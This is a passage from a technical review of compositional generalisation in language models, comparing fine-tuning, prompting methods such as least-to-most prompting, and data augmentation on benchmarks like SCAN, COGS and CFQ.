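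A lack of room to improve does not seem to explain the flat curves. Qiu and colleagues checked a sample of errors by hand and blamed faulty or ambiguous data for only about 15% of them on GeoQuery's compositional splits and 10% on the cross-domain calendar requests. They also cut CFQ's training set to about 1,000 examples, which lowered accuracy enough to leave plenty of room for improvement even on a random split. Larger fine-tuned T5 models still did worse than smaller ones on that split.

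Training settings are harder to rule out as an explanation. Qiu and colleagues picked the learning rate for fine-tuning using T5-base and PaLM-8B, then used it for the larger models too. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that larger models do best with smaller learning rates, so the shared rate may have held them back. For prompt tuning, they picked the rate using T5-3B, which would favour the larger models. The contrast between the two methods may therefore be somewhat exaggerated.

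### New structures in COGS

The COGS scores in the table combine lexical and structural types. Kim and colleagues published separate scores for the two, using four sizes of T5 fine-tuned on the original COGS words and logical forms.

| Accuracy on COGS (%) | Lexical types | Structural types |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 96.3 | 5.3 |
| T5-large | 97.1 | 0.0 |
| T5-XL (3 billion) | 82.9 | 0.1 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 97.4 | 0.6 |

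The three larger models come from a revised release of T5, so they differ from T5-base in more than size. T5-base's structural average has also varied between about 3% and 10% in other studies, so its small lead here is unreliable. Still, there is no sign that having 50 times as many weights helped. Kim and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had no known meaningful benefit for structural generalisation, even though the pretraining text probably contained some of the structures that COGS withholds.

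The shorter logical forms change this picture. All the fine-tuned models that Qiu and colleagues tested scored above 85.7%, the ceiling for a model with no structural generalisation. Even if PaLM-62B made no lexical errors, its 93.6% requires an average on the three structural types of

$$\frac{21 \times 93.6 - 18 \times 100}{3} \approx 55\%$$

For T5-11B, the same calculation gives at least 29%, compared with the 0.6% that T5-XXL scored on the original forms. The output format therefore affects T5's structural scores much more than model size does. PaLM-62B's result suggests that size may help once the format is easier, but that result comes from one run and 50 sentences of each type. Deeply nested phrases remained the most common source of errors for the fine-tuned models.

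### Does fine-tuning erase what pretraining gave?

T5-11B was pretrained on a great deal of text in which a team is a group of people who attend meetings. Fine-tuning on calendar requests rewards it only for producing the right training outputs, and in nearly all the training examples, treating the words after "meeting" as part of the event works well enough. Fine-tuning doesn't penalise the model for losing knowledge that those examples don't require, and adjusting all of its weights gives it many ways to fit their patterns.

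The prompt-tuning results fit this account, because the frozen model keeps everything it learned in pretraining and benefits more from being larger. Patel and colleagues' SCAN experiment also fits, since a pretrained network generalised well only when most of its weights stayed frozen. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* found that overtraining made larger models assign much lower probabilities to correct test answers, although they were generally more accurate than smaller models.

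Other results don't fit the idea that the main problem is knowledge lost in fine-tuning. Prompt-tuned T5-11B got 83% of ordinary scheduling requests right, and the fine-tuned version got 84%. But on requests that combined two skills, prompt tuning averaged 11% and fine-tuning 35%. If lost knowledge were the main problem, the prompt-tuned model should have done better on these, because its original weights were frozen. It seems to have learned too little from the few combined examples in its training set.

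Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning and in-context learning more evenly. They gave 18 models of 0.5 to 13 billion weights the same strings from artificial grammars, either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt. They tested whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. Fine-tuning was usually better on the grammar the model had learned. On grammars with some of the rules changed, the two methods did equally well, but neither did well except on the most similar grammar. Fine-tuning therefore had no clear disadvantage in that test, although coping with changed rules is different from combining familiar ones in a new way.

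Qiu and colleagues did not test what knowledge their models retained after fine-tuning. T5-11B may have lost its knowledge of teams, or it may have retained that knowledge but not used it when writing calendar programs. One could distinguish these possibilities by asking the fine-tuned model ordinary questions about the same sentences.

### Size comparisons with newer models

The T5 and PaLM results all date from 2022 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on the same benchmarks with current models. The closest recent study is Ma and Anand's *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tuned all the weights of three Qwen3 models to write short programs that transform grids of numbers, for example by rotating a grid and then recolouring it. Each task shows three grids before and after the change, and the model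 has to find a program that also works on other grids. Before fine-tuning, the models could not write any programs in the language these tasks use.

The training set had 450 programs with a single function and either 100 or 250 programs with functions nested two deep. The scores below are the share of test tasks for which at least one of 64 attempts was right, which is much more lenient than the usual measure. With 100 nested examples, a single attempt by the 8-billion-parameter model was right only about 2% of the time.

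| Tasks solved within 64 attempts (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 100 nested examples | 17.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| Two levels, 250 nested examples | 29.6 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| Three levels, 100 nested examples | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The first two rows rise with model size, unlike most of the fine-tuning curves from 2022. Making the model eight times larger added 7 to 8 points, while increasing the nested examples from 100 to 250 added 11 to 15. The evidence for the effect of size is weak because the smallest and largest models had only one run each. With 100 nested examples, runs of the 8-billion-weight model ranged from 5% to 21%, and the average for that model excludes the worst run.

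Model size made no difference to performance on programs one level deeper than those in training, just as it had not helped T5 with new structures in COGS. When Ma and Anand trained only a small number of weights added to the 8-billion-weight model, the result was within the range of full fine-tuning. That counts slightly against the idea that updating every weight harms generalisation, but the models had no earlier knowledge of this programming language to lose.

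In Ghosh and colleagues' results, the effect of size also depended on the method. After fine-tuning on about 512 examples, all 18 models were nearly perfect on the grammar they were learning, whatever their size. With in-context learning, the largest model was the best in some families, including Qwen and Llama-2, but a 7-billion-weight Mistral model beat a 12-billion-weight one.

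## Language models prompted to work step by step

In 2022 experiments by Qiu and colleagues, PaLM-540B got only 8% of CFQ's MCD questions right from examples in its prompt. Later that year Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model trained on program code as well as text, reached 95%, also without fine-tuning on CFQ. It was prompted to analyse each question first and then build the query piece by piece. With similar prompts, it scored above 99% on COGS and on SCAN's length split. These scores match or beat those of the best structure-aware parsers, but the researchers wrote a good deal of linguistic structure into the prompts.

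### Breaking a SCAN command into parts

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that chain-of-thought prompting, an earlier technique, often fails when the test problem is harder than the examples in the prompt. Those examples include worked reasoning, and the model writes out similar reasoning before it answers.

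Least-to-most prompting has two stages, each with its own prompt. In the first, the model lists simpler subproblems. In the second, it solves them in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next one. If *E* is a fixed set of examples and *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the subproblems, the model's answer to subproblem *i* is

$$y_i = \text{LM}(E,\; s_1, y_1,\; \ldots,\; s_{i-1}, y_{i-1},\; s_i)$$

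For SCAN, the first prompt has eight examples of how to split a command. Given "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model produces these subproblems:

1. "look right"
2. "look around right"
3. "look around right thrice"
4. "walk twice"

The second prompt has 14 example commands, each with its translation explained. The model translates "look right" as a right turn followed by LOOK. For "look around right" it repeats that result four times, and for "thrice" it repeats the new result three times. When it reaches the full command, the translations of both halves are already in the prompt, so it only has to join them.

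The full output has 26 actions, but the model writes only a short expression with multiplication signs, such as `"LOOK" * 2`, and a script expands it. All three kinds of prompt in the table used this notation. T5 had to write every action, so its length-split scores are not directly comparable.

| SCAN, length split (%) | Standard examples | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-001 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 60.7 |
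| text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | 6.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 99.7 |

Chain-of-thought prompting with the same 14 explained examples did no better than standard prompting, so the explanations were not enough without splitting the command. Accuracy with the same least-to-most prompt ranged from 61% to 99.7%, depending on the model. The best model made only 13 errors. In six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around", and in the other seven it treated "after" as "and".

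Zhou and colleagues report the same accuracy on SCAN's other splits, but those results are less informative. They chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of all SCAN commands, and one of them, "jump left", shows the model part of what the "jump" test is meant to withhold. NQG had to work out SCAN's rules from the ordinary training set, whereas Codex received examples that people had selected to illustrate those rules.

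### Parsing the sentence first

Sentences in CFQ and COGS are harder to split up than SCAN commands. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) identified three obstacles in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. First, dividing an English sentence requires some grammatical analysis. Second, CFQ has more than 50 types and relations and COGS has hundreds of verbs, too many to illustrate in one prompt. Third, some phrases have no fixed translation. In CFQ, for example, "a art director" sometimes becomes a condition on what a person is, and sometimes a relation between a person and a particular film.

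Their method, dynamic least-to-most prompting, has three stages. Take the question "Which film editor was influenced by a cinematographer that wrote M3 and M5".

1. *Parse the question.* One prompt makes the model mark the noun phrases, which leaves "Which N1 was influenced by N2 that wrote N3". Another makes it mark "N2 that wrote N3" as a unit. Further prompts deal with verb phrases, parts of speech and the base forms of verbs. A few lines of Python then assemble the pieces into a tree.
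2. *Choose examples.* A program searches a pool of solved questions for ones whose trees share parts with this tree. It picks between 4 and 35 of them for each CFQ question.
3. *Solve the parts in order.* The model first translates "Which film editor was influenced by a cinematographer". It then adds "that wrote M3", and finally M5.

Each subproblem in the third stage is a complete question, which gives the model the context it needs to translate ambiguous phrases. Comments in the prompt also mark the new words at each step.

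Drozdov and colleagues chose 1,000 training examples at random for the CFQ pool, about 1% of the training set. For COGS, they picked 89 training examples by hand to cover the different kinds of verb, and added the same 28 examples to every prompt.

| Accuracy (%) | CFQ, MCD | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 34.6 | 89.8 |
| LeAR | 90.9 | 97.7 |
| Codex, dynamic least-to-most | 95.0 | 99.2 |

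Drozdov and colleagues made both tasks somewhat easier for Codex. On CFQ, they replaced the long database names with readable ones such as "art_directed" and removed redundant clauses, though the same changes altered T5-base's score by no more than two points. On COGS, they used the shorter logical forms without variables, and the T5-base score in the table is also based on these forms. They also added any closing brackets missing from the end of an output, which raised the COGS score from 97.8% to 99.2%.

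### What each stage added

During development, Drozdov and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on 100 CFQ questions.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Errors in types | Errors in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples chosen by parse | 55 | 24 | 11 |
| Plus brackets around phrases | 67 | 18 | 10 |
| Plus solving the parts in order | 83 | 15 | 0 |
| Plus worked reasoning for basic questions | 99 | 0 | 0 |

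A "product" is a question whose query needs a clause for every pairing, such as each director with each film. Solving the parts in order removed all errors of this kind, which is the study's clearest sign that working step by step helps with composition.

The final jump from 83% to 99%, however, came mostly from fixing type errors, where the model wrongly added or left out a clause such as "is a person". CFQ has its own conventions about when a query should state the type, so the worked reasoning may have taught Codex those conventions more than how to combine meanings. All of these gains are approximate because they were measured on only 100 questions.

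On a larger sample of 500 questions from one CFQ split, Codex scored 69.8% with ordinary examples, 75.4% with chain of thought and 94.4% with the full method. Voting over 16 answers raised the first two scores to 80.8% and 87.2%. Even the simplest of these prompts, which involved no decomposition, did far better than PaLM-540B's 8%. Codex's training on code, the readable names and a more lenient comparison of queries could all have contributed, but nobody has measured their separate effects. The ordinary examples were chosen simply for sharing words with the question, but their 69.8% is also higher than the 55% for examples chosen by parse. The samples differ, but there is no sign that choosing examples by parse helps unless the prompt also uses the parse.

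### Who supplied the structure?

One interpretation attributes the improvement to the pretrained model. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language, minds and neural networks, cites the rise on SCAN from 16.7% to 99.7% and concludes that, at least in some cases, compositionality can emerge from in-context learning in a model trained to predict the next word. The review credits both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, although chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2% on SCAN.

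There are good reasons to hold this view. Codex had no component designed to build trees, and its weights stayed fixed. It learned to mark the phrases of new sentences from a few dozen examples, which it could hardly have done unless its weights already encoded a lot of English grammar. Weaker models also scored lower with the same SCAN prompt, so Codex's score was not due to the prompt alone.

People chose the phrase types to look for in a sentence (noun phrases, subclauses and verb phrases) and the order in which to find them. They also wrote the example parses, the code that builds the tree and the rules for choosing examples. LeAR learns its trees without seeing any examples of them. The claim that Codex needed only 1% of the training data leaves out the example parses, a kind of supervision that neither T5 nor LeAR received.

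The COGS prompts contain the structures that COGS withholds from training. Several of the 28 fixed examples have a phrase like "on the table" attached to a subject. One pairs "a song in the camera ate the atom" with its logical form, in which "in the camera" modifies the agent. The parsing prompts also include a sentence with clauses nested 12 levels deep, as deep as any in the test, and another with 13 nested prepositional phrases. These deep examples are paired with brackets, not logical forms, and the translation examples never nest more than two levels. Codex therefore still had to repeat the nesting step more times than the translation examples showed. But all three structural types appear in the prompts in some form, so Codex's 99.2% doesn't measure structural generalisation in the way the T5 and AM parser scores do.

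A further complication, as with any pretrained model, is that Codex may have trained on SCAN, CFQ and COGS, which were all public before 2022. Drozdov and colleagues argue against memorisation because Codex scored 0% on CFQ when given only an instruction to translate English into SPARQL. This is weak evidence, since a model without examples could hardly guess the exact format that the scoring requires. Their better argument is that the intermediate questions were new, so Codex could not have memorised the answers.

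The results on ordinary arithmetic problems suggest that finding the right decomposition is often the hard part. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain of thought 60.9%. The gap was larger on problems that need at least five steps, where least-to-most scored 45.2% and chain of thought 39.1%. Zhou and colleagues found that once they broke the failed problems down by hand, the model could solve almost all of them. They say the SCAN score was near-perfect because SCAN commands are easy to split, and that a decomposition prompt written for one domain usually doesn't work in another. LeAR's operations and Herzig and colleagues' output formats usually don't transfer between domains either.

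### Replacing an architecture with a prompt

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether general language models can replace specialised architectures. It covers nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and protein structures. It does not cover semantic parsing, but its distinctions are useful here.

Rezaee separates eight things that "replacing" a specialised model could mean. Four of them apply directly to Codex and LeAR:

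- *Functional* replacement means similar accuracy. Codex achieved this on CFQ and COGS.
- *Statistical* replacement means similar accuracy from a similar amount of data. Codex used far fewer task examples, but it also had its pretraining and the example parses.
- *Computational* replacement means similar accuracy at a similar cost. Codex is a very large model that has to run many times for each sentence, so this is unlikely.
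- *Structural* replacement means that the model reproduces the bias that the specialised architecture enforces.

High accuracy is not enough to establish the last of these. Rezaee proposes testing it by changing an input in a way that should make no difference and measuring the largest change in the output:

$$\max_{\pi} |f(x) - f(\pi(x))|$$

Here *f* is the model and *π* is a change such as relabelling the nodes of a graph. A comparable test for a parser would replace "the cake" with "the cake on the table" in many sentences and check that the rest of each meaning stayed the same. In the AM parser, the Apply operation guarantees this as long as the tree is right. Prompting does not guarantee it, and Drozdov and colleagues did not test whether it held.

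Rezaee also asks where the structural computation takes place. Some systems leave it to the language model, and others have the model write a program or call a tool to do it. The SCAN system is partly of the second kind, because the model writes a short expression that a script expands. In the CFQ system, a human-written program instead determines when to call the model and which examples to show it.

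Rezaee's review concludes that a prompt can rarely recover a bias that an architecture enforces. The direct evidence is narrow and comes mainly from tasks where the order of a list should not matter. In those tasks, prompting failed to make models ignore the order until researchers changed how the network encodes position. Rezaee, the review's only author, also screened the papers alone, and 40% of the sources are preprints. The review observes more generally that when a specialised architecture disappears, the specialisation has often moved to another part of the system. This fits Codex well, since much of the specialisation in these experiments moved into the prompts and the code around the model.

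Rezaee describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three forecasting systems and found that accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. A similar experiment could measure what Codex contributes to Drozdov and colleagues' system, by replacing it with a conventional parser in the first stage or a table of rules in the third and keeping the rest of the system the same.

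### Current models and ARC-AGI-2

Codex is long out of date, and today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps without a hand-made decomposition prompt. They have made clear progress on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Some puzzles combine several rules.

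Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). It is therefore no longer plausible that general-purpose AI systems cannot combine rules in unfamiliar puzzles.

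This does not reveal whether pretraining was responsible, because the two models may differ in at least four ways:

- GPT-6.2 Astra may have had more or better pretraining.
- OpenAI may have trained it further on reasoning problems, possibly including similar puzzles.
- It may have done more reasoning on each puzzle before answering.
- Its architecture may be different in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

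Step-by-step reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since o3 was already a reasoning model and scored only 3%. The software around a model can also affect its score. Mowshowitz reports that on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

ARC-AGI-2 also lacks the main control in SCAN and COGS, a known training set from which the designers removed particular combinations. Even if a puzzle is new, nobody outside the company that trained the model can check whether the model's training data included the same pair of rules. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to test the same model before and after its later training, with fixed limits on reasoning, on a task whose vocabulary and structures they control.

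### Limits that survive pretraining

Some weaknesses seem to come from the Transformer itself. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied copying and retrieval, which are much simpler than parsing. A model can copy a string with no repeated symbols by searching the input for the symbol it has just written and then writing the one that follows. This method fails on "a b c b d", where "b" is followed by "c" in one place and "d" in another, so the model has to keep track of which "b" it has reached.

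Their predictions rest on C-RASP, a small programming language designed to resemble what Transformers can compute. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about training, a Transformer will generalise to longer inputs if the task has a program in an extended version of this language. Experiments suggest that it will not generalise if no such program exists. There is a program for copying strings without repeated symbols, but not for copying strings with repeats. There is also one for finding the symbol after the *first* occurrence of a given symbol, but not after its *last*.

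Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The model was perfect on all six tasks that have a program but lost accuracy on all four that don't, so pretraining had not removed the limit.

Pretraining affected which abilities were easy to bring out with a prompt. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were better at copying forwards than backwards, and better at finding the symbol to the right of a given one than the symbol to its left. In theory, both directions are equally hard. The difference largely disappeared in GPT-2 after fine-tuning, so it came from pretraining, not the architecture.

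With examples in the prompt, the larger models copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, even when the strings contained repeats. Errors appeared when they copied passages of scrambled Latin about 500 tokens long, nearly always starting at a token with more than one possible successor, as the theory would suggest. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, so these errors would seldom matter in ordinary use. They could matter when copying code identifiers or DNA sequences, for which Veitsman and colleagues suggest using a separate copying tool.

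This evidence is limited because the fine-tuning experiment used a single model, which is small and old by current standards, and the proof covers only networks that encode absolute positions. Yao and Koller's T5 also copied answers much longer than any in its training data, although those answers must often have repeated words like "the". *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) argues more generally that any fixed Transformer has a length beyond which it cannot produce most sequences, whatever the prompt. The paper tests this by fine-tuning pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols and then giving them longer ones, and it interprets the results as support for such a limit.

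These limits matter for compositional generalisation because a model that builds an answer in stages has to copy earlier results correctly. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, Codex had to join the last letters of a list of words, one word at a time. Accuracy fell from 94% with four words to 74% with 12, mainly because the model dropped or added a letter when extending its previous answer. Decomposition makes each step easier, but more steps create more chances for such errors.

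Architecture can also affect how well a language model learns. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal numbers. They tuned the shape of these curves on one dataset, froze them, and used them to train new models from scratch, carrying over only 128 numbers from the first stage.

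Across more than 6,000 small models, the tuned curves improved results on all seven datasets of ordinary text, code and mathematics. Curves tuned on one kind of text often helped with another, but those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language. The benefit disappeared when Teney and colleagues tuned the curves on scrambled text, so the curves must capture something about the order of the tokens and not just their frequencies. The gains were modest in fully trained models. For example, accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose from 88.4% to 89.7% in a 12-layer network.

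This is evidence that the standard Transformer is not the best learner for every kind of data, but it is little evidence about grammar. The tuned curves contain no explicit linguistic rules, and the experiments measured ordinary prediction and accuracy, not performance on withheld combinations. The models had only 40 to 120 million weights, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would hold in larger models.

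## Teaching structure through training data instead of architecture

Teney and colleagues adjusted the Transformer to suit its data. Another approach leaves the architecture alone and trains the network on data chosen to teach it structure. The structural bias is then in the network's weights, as it is after ordinary pretraining.

The results depend heavily on how closely the data match the task. T5 gets 99.5% on COGS after training on extra examples from a grammar learned on the same dataset. Data less related to the task, such as program code or strings of brackets, bring much smaller gains, and sometimes none.

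### Sampling new examples from a learned grammar

In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) built on NQG, the grammar-learning system that Shaw and colleagues had combined with T5. NQG can only translate sentences it is given. Their newer system, the Compositional Structure Learner (CSL), also learns how likely each rule is, so it can generate new sentences together with their translations.

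1. *Learn the rules.* CSL learns its rules in much the same way as NQG, and ends up with 20 for SCAN.
2. *Learn the probabilities.* CSL estimates how often each rule fills each slot of another rule.
3. *Generate examples.* CSL samples 100,000 new pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. *Fine-tune T5.* T5-base trains on the original and generated examples in roughly equal amounts.

In the first step, CSL tries to minimise

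$$L = \sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} |\alpha| + |\beta| - k_\alpha \ln \hat{p}(\alpha|\beta) - k_\beta \ln \hat{p}(\beta|\alpha)$$

Here α is the English side of a rule and β is the output side. The first two terms measure their lengths, and the *k* terms are fixed settings. The term *p̂*(β|α) is the share of training examples containing α that also contain β. The formula therefore favours a small grammar whose rules have two sides that usually occur together. A rule pairing "thrice" with JUMP would get a large penalty, because many commands with "thrice" involve no jumping.

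The second step makes new combinations possible. The probability of a whole derivation *z* is a product over its rules:

$$p(z) = \prod_{r \in z} p(r \mid r_{\text{parent}}, i)$$

The probability of each rule *r* depends only on the rule directly above it and the slot *i* that it fills. In "jump twice and walk", the probability of "walk" depends on whether it is the second half of an "and" command, but not on what the first half contains. CSL can therefore put familiar phrases into contexts where they never appeared in training.

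| Accuracy (%) | T5-base | T5-base with CSL examples |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 14.4 | 99.2 |
| SCAN, MCD | 15.4 | 99.4 |
| COGS | 89.8 | 99.5 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 41.8 | 67.8 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, cross-domain, 8 examples | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, cross-domain, 32 examples | 59.0 | 70.4 |

The COGS scores use the shorter logical forms, because this kind of grammar cannot handle variables. Even if T5 made no lexical errors, an overall score of 99.5% requires an average of at least 96% on the three structural types.

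T5 probably didn't have to go beyond the nesting depths in its training data to achieve this. Sequence-to-sequence models are bad at producing outputs longer than those they were trained on, so Qiu and colleagues made CSL favour longer sentences when sampling for COGS. They let it apply rules up to 20 levels deep, while COGS test sentences have at most 12 levels of nesting. The result is good evidence that T5 can learn deep nesting from examples, but not that it can handle nesting deeper than it has seen. The AM parser, by contrast, was trained on only two levels of nesting and handled up to 12.

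The results on human-written questions are more impressive in one respect, because T5 evidently learned something from the generated examples that it could apply to phrasing CSL's grammar could not parse. The grammar covers only 29% of the test questions in GeoQuery's length split, yet training on the examples raised T5's accuracy on the rest from 35.4% to 61.3%. As a result, the augmented T5 scored 67.8% on the whole split, compared with 51.7% for a system that used CSL's answers where it had any and ordinary T5's elsewhere. On the questions the grammar did cover, however, the augmented T5 was less accurate than CSL, at 83.6% against 91.6%.

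### Which examples to generate

Extra examples can also lower accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues used GECA, the simpler method of swapping text fragments, T5's score on SCAN's length split fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. They note that GECA can generate incorrect examples. CSL's examples lowered accuracy by about one point on calendar requests that involve a single skill.

Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*, investigated which examples are worth adding. They sampled logical forms from a grammar and used a model to turn each one into a sentence, a method called backtranslation. On COGS, CFQ, GeoQuery and SCAN, examples that followed the distribution of the test data helped far more than examples that followed the training data. Giving every grammar rule the same probability worked almost as well as imitating the test data. A likely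 reason is that equal probabilities make rare and deeply nested structures more common than in the training set.

CSL's results seem to conflict with this, since its learned probabilities did better than equal ones on most splits. But the two methods use different grammars. CSL's rules connect English with the output and may include mistakes, which equal probabilities would make more common, while Yao and Koller needed a grammar only for the formal language. On the calendar requests, Qiu and colleagues also found that flatter probabilities could help, because these produced more than 15 times as many examples combining the two skills.

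Choosing what to sample is therefore another way to supply prior knowledge. Someone who expects deep nesting in the test can generate training examples that contain it, as Qiu and colleagues did for COGS.

### STEP: practice at transforming sentences

Grammar-based augmentation must be redone for every new task. Lindemann and colleagues wanted to teach T5 a structural bias once and reuse it. They suspected that pretrained models encode a lot of syntax but have had little training in using it to produce structured outputs. Yao and Koller's 2022 probes of BART had suggested something similar.

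STEP adds a training stage between T5's original pretraining and fine-tuning. It extends an earlier method, SIP, which trained a Transformer to simulate finite-state transducers, simple machines that convert one string into another. The Transformer received a description of a machine and an input string, and had to write the machine's output. STEP applies the same idea to operations on grammatical trees.

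1. *Parse some text.* A parser finds the dependency trees of 2.1 million sentences from T5's pretraining data. A dependency tree links words and labels each link, so in "Mary saw a cat", "Mary" is the subject of "saw" and "cat" is its object.
2. *Choose a random transformation.* A program assigns one of 14 operations to each of up to 20 kinds of link. For example, an operation may reverse two phrases, put one in labelled brackets or delete it.
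3. *Transform the sentence.* If the operations bracket subjects and objects and delete articles, "Mary saw a cat" becomes `saw ( nsubj Mary ) ( obj cat )`.
4. *Train T5 to do the same.* T5 receives the operations and the sentence but not the tree, so it has to work out the grammar itself. Every other training step uses T5's original task of filling in missing words, to preserve what it already knows.
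5. *Fine-tune on the real task.* Nobody has a list of operations for translating English into logical forms. A set of adjustable vectors takes the place of the list, and fine-tuning changes these along with the rest of the network.

Each item in the list of operations is a vector that adds together an embedding for the kind of link, *R*, and one for the operation, *f*:

$$h = E_{\text{link}}(R) + E_{\text{operation}}(f)$$

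Because the links and operations are separate, T5 can receive combinations of them that it has not seen. In fine-tuning, the adjustable vectors start from averages of these, which should help T5 reuse what it practised.

The SLOG results below use the shorter logical forms for T5 and the original forms for the AM parser. "Simple STEP" is a control that applies the same operation to every link in a sentence.

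| Mean accuracy on SLOG (%) | T5-base | Simple STEP | STEP | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 71.1 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| Modifiers in new positions | 79.5 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 69.6 |
| New gap positions | 81.4 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 20.7 |
| New wh-questions | 82.4 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 57.0 |
| All 17 types | 77.6 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 70.8 |

The AM parser does worse than every version of T5 in three of the four groups and does better only on nesting. Its disadvantage is partly due to format, as the earlier SLOG results showed.

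STEP's overall gain over T5 is only 1.7 points, less than the variation between runs, but its accuracy on individual constructions changed much more, in both directions. STEP raised accuracy on deeply nested clauses from 42.5% to 74.5%, and on prepositional phrases in subjects from 74.5% to 95.3%. But on relative clauses about an indirect object, such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", accuracy fell from 62.9% to 16.5%. A version of T5 trained to write out dependency trees scored 86.8% on these clauses, so the drop seems to come from the transformations and not from extra exposure to syntax.

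This method falls far short of built-in rules on deep centre embedding. STEP raised T5's score on SLOG's deep cases from 8.9% to 17.3%, and Simple STEP raised it to 22.7%, but the AM parser scores 99.5%. The parsed text contained no clear cases of centre embedding even two levels deep, so some of what T5 learned from the practice sentences carried over to a structure they lacked.

Lindemann and colleagues also tested STEP on ATIS, a set of questions about flights. In the length split, the training queries contain up to three conditions and the test queries at least four. STEP scored 38.4%, compared with 32.0% for T5 and 41.4% for the specialised model that tags words with output tokens and then orders them. On a random split, STEP scored 84.2%, close to T5's 85.5%, while the specialised model scored 76.6%. STEP therefore gained most of the specialised model's advantage on longer queries while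 keeping most of T5's advantage on the random split. But the specialised model's score on the length split varied by more than 13 points between runs, so the size of its remaining lead over STEP is uncertain.

The benefits were clearer when T5 had only 100 task examples. STEP raised accuracy from 40.2% to 57.9% on turning active sentences into passives, and from 34.4% to 53.8% on dividing sentences into phrases. It made no difference on a task that involves emphasising a particular verb.

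Lindemann and colleagues found direct evidence that fine-tuned models reuse what they practised. They identified attention heads (parts of the network that gather information from particular positions) that look up the operation for a given kind of link, then fine-tuned the model on ten artificial transformation tasks. Blocking the relevant heads from reading the adjustable vectors lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, while blocking randomly chosen look-up heads in the same way lowered it by less than one.

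### Does simpler language help?

Ordinary pretraining text might teach some of the same bias without anyone designing transformations. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which text does this best. They pretrained T5-style models on different collections of text, then fine-tuned them to turn statements into questions, such as "The cat can sleep" into "Can the cat sleep?" Such examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The test uses sentences like "The cat that has eaten can sleep", for which the first rule gives "Has the cat that eaten can sleep?" and the second gives the correct question, "Can the cat that has eaten sleep?"

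The scores below show how often the model put the right auxiliary first. This is a more lenient measure than exact match.

| Pretraining text | Words | Right auxiliary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73 |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27 |
| Web pages (C4) | 100 million | 67 |
| C4 plus speech to children | 105 million | 60 |

Pretraining on five million words of speech to children worked better than pretraining on twenty times as much text from Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences or both make the grammar easier to learn. But adding this speech to the web pages did not help, and they speculate that it might work better as a separate first stage. Their other test, turning active sentences into passives, is much less informative here because the models pretrained on speech to children, or on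 at least 100 million words of other text, all scored between 98% and 100%.

The advantage of simple language may not be general. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words of either Wikipedia or a mixture of transcribed speech and simple writing, then tested whether the models gave correct sentences a higher probability than incorrect ones. They conclude that the simpler mixture is better for questions like those above, but the average scores they report for Transformers are about 5 to 9 points higher with Wikipedia. The mixture did better on tests of when "want to" can become "wanna", as expected given that Wikipedia hardly ever uses "wanna".

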